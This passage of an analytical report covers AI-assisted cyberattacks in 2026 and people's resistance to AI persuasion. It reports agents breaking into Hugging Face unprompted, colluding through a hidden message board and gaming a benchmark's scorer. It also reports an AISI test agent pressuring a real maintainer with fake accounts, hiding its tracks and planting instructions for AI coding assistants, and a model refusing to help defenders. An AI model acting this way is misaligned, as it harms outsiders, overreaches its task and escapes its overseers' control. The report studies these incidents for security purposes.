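Investigators also found ARTEX on servers used against Japanese companies, and eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that eight firms had disclosed breaches. But attacks in Japan varied in how much they relied on AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three other sets of attack servers, which the security company Trend Micro examined.

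The most automated set of intrusions was run in October 2026 with CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool. Forty-four agents divided the work, from the first scouting to stealing data and writing reports. In a short time they probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format.

A second operator directed the attacks personally and used a language model to speed up planning and toolmaking. In a 24-day campaign in August and September, this attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, commercial records, Windows passwords and email data. The third operator, an experienced attacker, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. This person ran at least six campaigns between January and October against network equipment and other exposed servers.

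CyberStrikeAI probed the 19 organisations, but Trend Micro did not say how many had data stolen. The second operator, who made more of the decisions, did steal data. More automation therefore let attackers try more targets, but these cases give no reason to think it increased the damage at each one. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) found that attackers still got in through old systems and configuration mistakes.

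### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

On 25 September 2026, a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents needed no further work from the hacker and broke into about 100 companies over the next few weeks, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The article calls such hackers "AI agent babysitters". The models cost about $5,000 to run, or $50 per break-in.

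The agents failed at about 92% of the sites, but each attempt cost only about $4. This helps to explain how attackers got past an obstacle that Anthropic described in 2025, which was that agents falsely reported finding working passwords. Such a report matters much less to a thief who can move on to the next of 1,200 websites than to a spy who needs to enter one particular ministry. Agents can also concentrate on a single victim. In October, the founder of the coding platform OpenCode wrote that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money.

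The models have improved as well. Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) describes an agent that scouted a target's network and moved through it independently. Two earlier assessments are therefore out of date, the 2025 judgement that agents could not complete attacks alone and the February 2026 finding by Bengio and colleagues that nobody had reported an attack AI carried out from start to finish.

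Attackers who supervise agents can still be careless, however. CrowdStrike found the bank attacker's session histories in folders that anyone could open, and one of the prompts contained personal details. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes another attacker who copied whole installations of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, including their histories, onto servers that other people could also control. A skilled accomplice could have told both attackers to remove these records. These cases may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to find the records of careless attackers.

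### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, without being told to, to steal the solutions to a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI was testing the agents on the benchmark and had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

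METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more detailed investigation on 26 August with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, adds that 700 of them later took part in the attack.

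*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different motive from OpenAI's first account. It reports that the agents learned to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then worked together for days to get its scoring software to accept the cheating. It concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a high score, a goal that people had given them. The agents chose the victim, planned and carried out the attack, and used what they learned. At least one agent refused to join in, calling another's conduct "malicious".

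The scale of the episode is clearer than the agents' reasons. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* still criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms. The records were also unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

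Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. Forlini reports that Hugging Face first asked a closed AI model for help with the defence, but the model refused because of its safety rules. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help fend off the agents. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July, so the agents were active for days, but those dates do not show when Hugging Face noticed the attack or how quickly it then contained the agents. Switching models was useful, but a company that had tested its defensive tools in advance would not have needed to switch during an attack.

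The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar cases, in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. AISI's agents also acted against outsiders during a test in 2026.

The table orders the main cases from the most human direction to the least.

| Intrusion | Decisions people made | Work AI did |
|---|---|---|
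| Network equipment in Japan and elsewhere, January–October 2026 | Planned and directed the attacks | Helped to write tools |
| Mapping server, August–September 2026 | Led the planning and the attack | Helped with plans and tools |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Chose targets, approved attacks and selected data | Scouted, broke in and sorted data |
| South Korean banks, September–October 2026 | Set the task and tried to sell the data | Found flaws, helped to break in and advised on buyers |
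| 1,200 websites, from September 2026 | Set the task | Carried out the attacks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Set up a test, with no order to attack | Chose the victim, planned and attacked |

AI has taken over the middle of the attack most completely. Except in the Hugging Face case, a person still supplied the purpose, and someone who steals customer records for money still has to find a way to sell them. A hostile AI system with its own purpose would not need a person to do either, so the Hugging Face case matters more to Karnofsky's argument about AI takeover than the more numerous ordinary thefts.

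### Skill and ability

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), Bruce Schneier offers an explanation of why this change is dangerous even while people remain in charge. He argues that for most of history a person had to be skilled to do something difficult, but that computers now let people do difficult things without that skill. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, an attack that would have required expertise. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools that others had written, needed much less. People using AI agents need even less, because the agents can adapt an attack to a new target with little instruction.

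Schneier worries mainly that AI agents let beginners do expert-level damage without belonging to any profession. Doctors, by comparison, know how to poison people but rarely do, partly because years of training also teach them a moral code. One reader replied that long training may work mainly by screening out impulsive or dangerous people, in which case bypassing it would still be harmful. The argument is weaker for hacking than for medicine, since many hackers teach themselves and never enter a profession that could restrain them.

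The bank attacker apparently had no plan for the money, which fits Schneier's description of ability without skill, but CrowdStrike did not measure how much this person knew about hacking. Schneier also accepts that all models do better when skilled people use them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) draw on a year of Anthropic's investigations to question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous that attacker is. If AI supplies the techniques, investigators may need to focus more on an attacker's aims and persistence.

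Schneier does not expect AI companies' restrictions to solve the problem for long, because people can run small open models that have no such restrictions. The bank attacker used a mix of models, which supports this view. Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found.

### More attackers and the value of a defender

If attacks need less human labour, attackers can launch more of them and more people can become attackers. Leatherman, an FBI official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*, said that "AI allows midtier actors to have nation-state-type capabilities". He thinks defenders cannot keep up without AI, but sees it as a way to amplify the FBI's workforce rather than replace it.

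The inequality for security-obsolescence shows why more attacks can make a human defender more valuable. Let N be the number of serious attacks on a company in a year and D the damage from each success. If an attack succeeds with probability p against AI alone and q against AI with a person, then

yearly saving from the person = N × (p − q) × D.

In an invented example, D is £1 million, p is 1% and q is 0.8%, because an engineer finds forgotten servers that the AI system missed. With ten attacks a year, the engineer saves £20,000 a year. If the post costs £80,000 a year, the engineer is security-obsolete at this task. If cheap agents raise the number of attacks to 100 a year, the engineer saves £200,000 and is worth employing.

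The calculation depends on the engineer making a difference. If the AI defender learns to find the forgotten servers, or if attacks become too fast for the engineer's work to matter, p − q falls to zero and no number of attacks can justify the post. Reducing the number of people needed to run an attack does not have this effect.

Another of Schneier's readers objected that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This is largely right when everyone uses the same tool to try the same route. A hundred copies of one failing attack would then count as roughly one attack in the formula, and the engineer would again cost too much. But Arete notes that ARTEX can keep probing and rapidly change its tactics, so a hundred attempts may include many different attacks. The reader also pointed out that once one attacker gets in, the others can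 follow.

Basic precautions therefore become more valuable as the number of attackers grows. An advisory from Eventus Security on AI-run campaigns against the Mexican government and Brazilian financial firms found that strong security settings could still stop agents from getting further. Trend Micro's researchers told The Hacker News that the work of AI attackers "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although they can now try thousands at once. The owner of the mapping server, for example, could have changed its default password months before anyone tried it, which would have kept out both the person who used it and any agent that tried it later.

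## The attack wave of autumn 2026 and the argument from speed

So many organisations reported break-ins in October 2026 that people in the security industry named the month "Black October". The month included much of the campaign against 1,200 websites, some of the thefts from South Korean banks and the emergency release of the PHP2Shell patches. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) lists other targets, including the US Federal Election Commission, Sony and the State Bank of India. Hackers also spoiled food in freezers across Europe and at US military bases by raising the temperature.

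The largest known loss came on 29 October, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea denied responsibility.

The break-ins continued in November. According to Ma, intruders reached the central controls of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Three US intelligence agencies discovered a breach that had exposed unclassified information, and hackers entered an FBI crime database. Britain's welfare ministry took many services offline on 27 November. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported on 1 December that the prime minister had said the attack on the ministry used AI. Canada's government also said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure.

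### What part AI played

Lake (2026) writes in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that some of October's incidents involved hackers with AI tools and others came from human error. There is good evidence of AI use in the attacks on the South Korean banks and the 1,200 websites. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also confirmed on 30 October that attackers had used AI agent tools in recent intrusions. The Binance thieves used deception to infect engineers' computers and then misused the company's own AI tool, so the case is weaker evidence of what attackers' AI can do. Ma's account of the Cloud One breach mentions a software vulnerability but no AI.

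In a few incidents, nobody had told the AI to do what it did. A Claude model working on a statistics project at Anthropic opened vote-count data from the US state of Georgia without being asked. Anthropic first said the model had got around a paywall, but later confirmed to the state that it had not and that the data was public. The security consultant Joseph Steinberg told Lake that companies could easily avoid many such incidents by testing AI on computers with no internet connection. If he is right, ordinary human error also helped cause these incidents.

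*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, lists 177 entries for 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. AI ran at least part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 entries and 13 of the 2025 entries. The ledger counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from greater interest in the subject. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

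A much larger total spread online in early November. Mark (2026) reposted a list of 129 "cyber incidents" from ten days in *Black October is causing billions in damages per PER DAY*, 21 of them supposedly big enough to rank among the worst of a normal year. But four of the first ten entries were not attacks. One was a database of Vietnamese airline passengers that had been open to anyone online, one was a newly found flaw in Linux, and two were laboratory results about what AI models could break into. The post also gives no source for its damage figure. At $2 billion a day, the least that "billions" could mean, the damage would total $20 billion over ten days, and the Binance theft accounts for less than a third of that.

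### Responders at capacity

Better evidence of a wave comes from the firms that organisations call after a break-in. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. The Israeli firm Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said it turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June.

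| Firm | What it counted | Change reported |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks in October | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents in October | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents in October | Up 72% on a year earlier |
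| LevelBlue | Incidents in October | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents in October | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents in October | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents in October | No change on a year earlier |

Counts of calls and requests probably exaggerate the rise, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another. Incident counts are more reliable, and most of the firms that gave them reported rises of 30% to 100%. All these firms profit from fear of attacks, but so do Sophos and Huntress, which saw no increase. Some of October's work came from ransomware gangs returning after a summer lull. Comparisons with October 2025 largely allow for this if the gangs take the same break every year.

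Each case also takes more work. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, says that demand rose by double digits in six weeks and that subcontractors were full too. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people. With teams of that size, a firm with 100 investigators can run only five to 20 cases at once instead of 100, so it might have to turn victims away even if attacks had not increased. The increase in work per case was smaller at Sophos, where billable hours rose 23% while the number of incidents stayed flat.

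Some of the extra work went into false alarms. At the security company Armadin, Samantha Lewis's team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits to find out which ones threatened customers, and many did not work.

The shortage is evidence that people are not yet obsolete in incident response, because companies with access to AI tools were still trying to hire investigators and could not get them. It is not proof, because demand reflects what victims think they need rather than how much loss investigators prevent. The shortage also gives firms a reason to automate. Lewis said the number of people needed was becoming "entirely untenable", and Bettencourt described staff who were exhausted by the caseload and afraid that the tools meant to relieve them would replace them.

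Attackers ran short of people as well. One of the companies that called Sygnia on 29 October tried to pay a ransomware gang, but the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

### The argument from speed

Hiring more investigators would not help if attacks finish before anyone can respond. The argument has five steps.

1. An attack takes a certain time to do its damage.
2. A defender needs time to detect the attack, decide what to do and contain it.
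3. A response that takes longer than the attack prevents none of the damage.
4. AI shortens attacks, while people read and decide no faster than before.
5. Human responses therefore prevent less and less, and only automated ones can keep up.

Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* draws this conclusion under the heading "We Need Agents to Fight Agents".

The Binance theft shows how much a few minutes can matter. The thieves emptied five of the exchange's internet-connected wallets of one currency within four minutes, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. They moved roughly $6.3 billion in about 20 minutes, as Sabin reported in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (2026). If r is the total time for detection, decision and containment, T is the length of the attack and the money leaves at a steady rate, then

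share of the loss prevented = 1 − r/T when r is less than T, and zero otherwise.

If T is 20 minutes, each minute of delay costs about $315 million. The response times below are invented, because Binance's published timeline shows how fast the thieves moved but not how fast Binance responded.

| Invented response | Detection | Decision | Containment | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone | 1 minute | None | 1 minute | $5.7 billion |
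| A person on duty decides | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 1 minute | $3.2 billion |
| A person has to be woken first | 1 minute | 28 minutes | 1 minute | Nothing |

Waiting eight minutes for a person to decide costs about $2.5 billion in this example. To justify the delay, that person would have to prevent software mistakes costing at least that much in total.

The theft took 20 minutes, but the attackers had spent five months preparing for it. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached one of them with a fake job offer, held several rounds of interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that colleague's computer and the internal AI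 tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft came nine days later, so even a slow investigator had time to stop it, provided that something had raised suspicion.

People could also limit the damage after the theft. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted. Step 3 is true of the theft itself, but the conclusion in step 5 leaves out what people can do before and after it.

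People often cite a second figure in support of step 4. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated in 2025. According to HaystackID, it reports a median of 22 seconds between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group. HaystackID adds that this is barely enough time for an analyst to read the alert. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours, over 1,300 times as long.

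Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* gives a simpler explanation for the drop than AI. Criminals who sell access to networks used to break in and then look for a buyer, but now they install the buyer's malware during the break-in. After the handover, the buyer still has to find something to steal or encrypt. Mandiant found that some attackers were staying hidden in networks for longer than before. For those intrusions, noticing the attacker at all matters far more than reacting within seconds.

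### Hutchins's reply

Security companies claim that AI has brought attackers up to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejected both claims in *Machine Speed is a lie*, posted on the blog MalwareTech on 3 September 2026.

Attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 infections by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Later malware also automated deception. Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in 2021, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and sent replies in their names. Hutchins estimates that an empty server on the internet today would probably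 receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day.

Language models are also slow compared with ordinary code. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Most criminals have little reason to build attacks with AI, because they want whatever is cheap and easy, and they can already buy good criminal software as a service.

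Hutchins, who spent more than a decade analysing attackers' own systems, thinks outsiders overestimate AI because they cannot see how much attackers already automate. Publicity makes this worse, since attacks that use AI are more likely to make the news than ordinary phishing emails. Security companies spent weeks discussing PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that no criminal had used. Hutchins argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are mostly old and that none needs AI.

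The point about marketing is fair. Palo Alto Networks sells AI defences, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns of autonomous attacks while promoting Google's own AI product against them. But a commercial motive does not make the warning false, and Hutchins wrote before Black October. The prediction about criminals has held up worst, because free tools such as ARTEX gave attackers looking for the easiest route a reason to choose AI.

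The claim about prevention has more support. In mid-2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI models that can hack on their own. Its recommendations included reducing the "attack surface" by exposing fewer systems to outsiders. Schneier on Security noted that security professionals had been giving the same advice for years, if not decades, and the agencies admitted that it was more urgent but not new. In *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), IBM's Steve Wallin likewise said that faster attacks make prevention and recovery more urgent.

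The agencies did not go as far as Hutchins. They also recommended using AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond faster, and warned that assumptions about risk could become outdated "in months, not years". Their statement therefore supports the view that old precautions still work, but not that defenders can do without AI.

### Attacks that adapt

SQL Slammer was fast, but it could only repeat one attack. Hutchins's comparison with worms may overlook what is new about AI agents, which can look for another way in when an attack fails.

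SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a group of agents that compromised thousands of logins in under six hours. Without an operator, the agents fixed technical problems and kept changing the internet addresses they used, so blocking one address would have achieved little. Their traffic also looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own network. But many precautions do not depend on recognising the attacker. For example, a stolen password is much less useful if the login also requires a physical security key.

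A case from Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, tests the reply more directly. A human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while specialised AI agents carried out the attack, sharing results and adapting as they went. The agents stole cloud access keys through a company's software development system, then tried to plant backdoors by altering its cloud server configuration files. They were stopped by branch protection, a set of rules about who may change important code and how. These rules often require a second person to approve a change, in which case an agent has to wait for a human however fast it works.

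The intruder then used the stolen keys to take over the company's own AI services and used their computing power for the next steps of the attack. One old precaution had worked at machine speed, as Hutchins would expect, but the attacker found another way to advance.

Suppose a company has 50 possible ways in and its precautions on each one work 99% of the time. A worm that tries a single route has a 1% chance of getting in. If the precautions fail independently, an agent that tries all 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The company can close routes it does not need or limit the damage from any one failure, and both are preventive measures. Hutchins's reply therefore still holds, but it requires much more thorough prevention than most organisations have managed so far.

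The slowness of language models also matters less than Hutchins suggests. An agent may take minutes to write an exploit, but the exploit then runs as fast as any other code. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system attacked flaws without human input. For a new target, a person would otherwise have to write the exploit, and would usually take longer.

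### Systems that are slow to patch

The flaws described in Markovic's report already had patches, so the attacks could succeed only on unpatched systems. This supports Hutchins, but speed still matters because defenders have to install a patch before attackers use the flaw, and AI has shortened the time they have.

As of 21 October, the US agency CISA had seen no exploitation of the PHP flaws. On 26 October it listed them as exploited and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Three days is little time for an agency that has to test a patch first, but a delay of days is far too long if an AI agent can write an exploit within hours.

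Responding to one attack can also delay protection against the next. After discovering the Cloud One breach, the Air Force blocked updates to the applications already on the platform, according to Ma's sources. Blocking updates may have been a sensible way to keep intruders from spreading, but it could also leave known flaws in those applications unpatched for longer.

Owners can still limit what an attacker can reach when patches are slow or do not exist. A freezer's control unit may never receive an update, but it rarely needs a connection to the public internet. Physical damage also takes time, unlike the loss of money or data. An attacker can change a freezer's setting in a moment, but the food takes hours to thaw, so an alarm and a person with a key may be enough to save it.

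Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit while defence has "not sped up". Yang thinks this imbalance may be temporary, because an AI system running alongside a website could one day install urgent patches by itself without interrupting the site's operation. Avoiding interruptions is the hard part. A small online shop might accept an occasional failed update to get same-day protection, but a hospital probably could not.

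## Whether people can withstand AI deception and persuasion

People's trust can't be fixed the way programmers patch software. It led a Binance employee to take a coding test for a job that did not exist, and the next employee may be just as trusting. Criminals have always exploited trust, but a convincing lie used to take a skilled person hours of research and writing, so they saved their best lies for valuable targets. AI can now research each target and write them a separate message for a few cents.

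If this argument is right, involving people in security may do more harm than good. An employee who can open a malicious file or approve a false invoice may raise expected losses, and the company would then be safer without that employee, even if they worked for free.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven AI models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in ten runs they also acted against real people and organisations. Nobody had told them to, as with the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

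In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to other people and hid instructions where it thought AI coding assistants might read and follow them. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

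The agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. AISI's security team discovered the attack on 28 July, after noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. For up to three days, the targets had to protect themselves without knowing that a test was under way. AISI conceded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

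The refusal shows that a person can withstand a frontier model that uses several false identities at once, but the maintainer had two advantages. The code could not enter the project without approval, so the maintainer could safely ignore the pressure. The maintainer could also read the code, so working out who was sincere mattered less. A clerk who gets an urgent call from a supposed chief executive has neither advantage.

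A single refusal doesn't show how often such tricks work. A trick that fools half of all maintainers will still fail half the time on a single attempt, and an agent can move on to another project with almost no effort. The conditions were also unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which is no longer its standard practice, and that the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits.

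Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have stopped if it had believed the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulator. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every replay with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

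The same researchers tested eight models on 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic's newer models were among those four, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently in real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it reasoned that the results it saw were fabricated. Maintainers can't yet rely on an AI agent to avoid targeting them just because they are real people.

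### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested political persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

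| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift in listeners' views (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They still lost to it by about four points.

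The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

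In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each listener could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

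These listeners had agreed to a conversation, but a covert persuader has to find a chance to make its case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

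The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a covert effect, but it was about a tenth the size of the open one. The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the policy mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

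### Why political persuasion is weak evidence about security

A thief only needs one person to do one thing once, such as entering a password or approving a transfer, and doesn't have to change anyone's opinions. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured therefore doesn't protect a victim who has second thoughts the next morning, because the money is already gone. An attacker can also raise a subject in the first line of an email, while the covert chatbot had to wait for it to come up.

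In other ways, the experiments make people look easier to deceive than they would be at work. The listeners risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the money they gave away came from a bonus of £1. They had no colleague to ask, and complying broke no rule. An accountant who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details has a reason to be suspicious and can check the request.

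The AI's method may not suit an impostor either. It won by producing more facts than a person could type, but a supposed colleague who sends 294 words in under a second is not very convincing. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did about as well as the coached debaters. That is still a high standard, but it suggests that AI's main advantage over skilled people in impersonation will be its lower price.

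### Phishing emails and false voices

Trials of phishing, in which a deceptive message tries to get someone to click a link or hand over a password, fit that expectation. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link in their email. The rate was 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person worked with the AI.

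This trial directly measured what a person adds to AI, which is rare, though the person was helping the attacker. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to half a person. The trial therefore found no sign that the human helped. Groups this small are too small to rule out a useful contribution, but the result gives criminals little reason to pay for human help.

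Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 7,700 people in a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They started with only email addresses, used these to collect personal information and had a language model write the messages. According to the security training company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, messaging all 7,700 people would cost about $231. Clicking a link is only the first step towards a break-in, so fewer accounts would be stolen than links clicked.

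Personal details seem to work partly by lowering people's guard. In a user study reported in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were. In the survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), the most personal workplace messages were rated only 7.6 points more convincing than the least personal, on a 100-point scale. But that survey asked people what they would do, so the near-tripling of real clicks is better evidence of how they behave.

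Listening carefully gives people little protection against fake phone calls. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance at telling AI-generated scam calls from recordings of people, and were often confident in their wrong answers. They took hesitations and breathing sounds as signs of a human, although an attacker can easily add both, and they mistook some real people for machines because those people spoke in a monotone.

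AI can also build trust over several days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long trial modelled on romance scams, in which participants did not know that one of their partners was an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human operator, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. This suggests that AI has advantages beyond its price. Price still matters, because the gangs that run these scams now depend on trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations.

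People are still very good at deception without AI. In April 2026, thieves whom investigators linked to North Korea stole a large amount of cryptocurrency after spending about six months building their victims' trust. The Binance thieves spent five months doing the same. Few companies are worth half a year of a skilled team's time, and this has protected the rest, much as a shortage of expert attention once protected obscure software. AI could remove that protection even if it were no better at deception than those teams.

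### Whether training can patch people

The kind of training people receive can affect whether they fall for phishing, at least for a while, so the claim that nobody can patch human judgement is too strong. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes one with 355 students and staff at a university. Ten days after training, the researchers sent everyone a fake request for their university password. Responses came from 13.4% of those who had learned rules for spotting phishing, compared with 7.5% of those who had been encouraged to be mindful, or to pay closer attention to each message.

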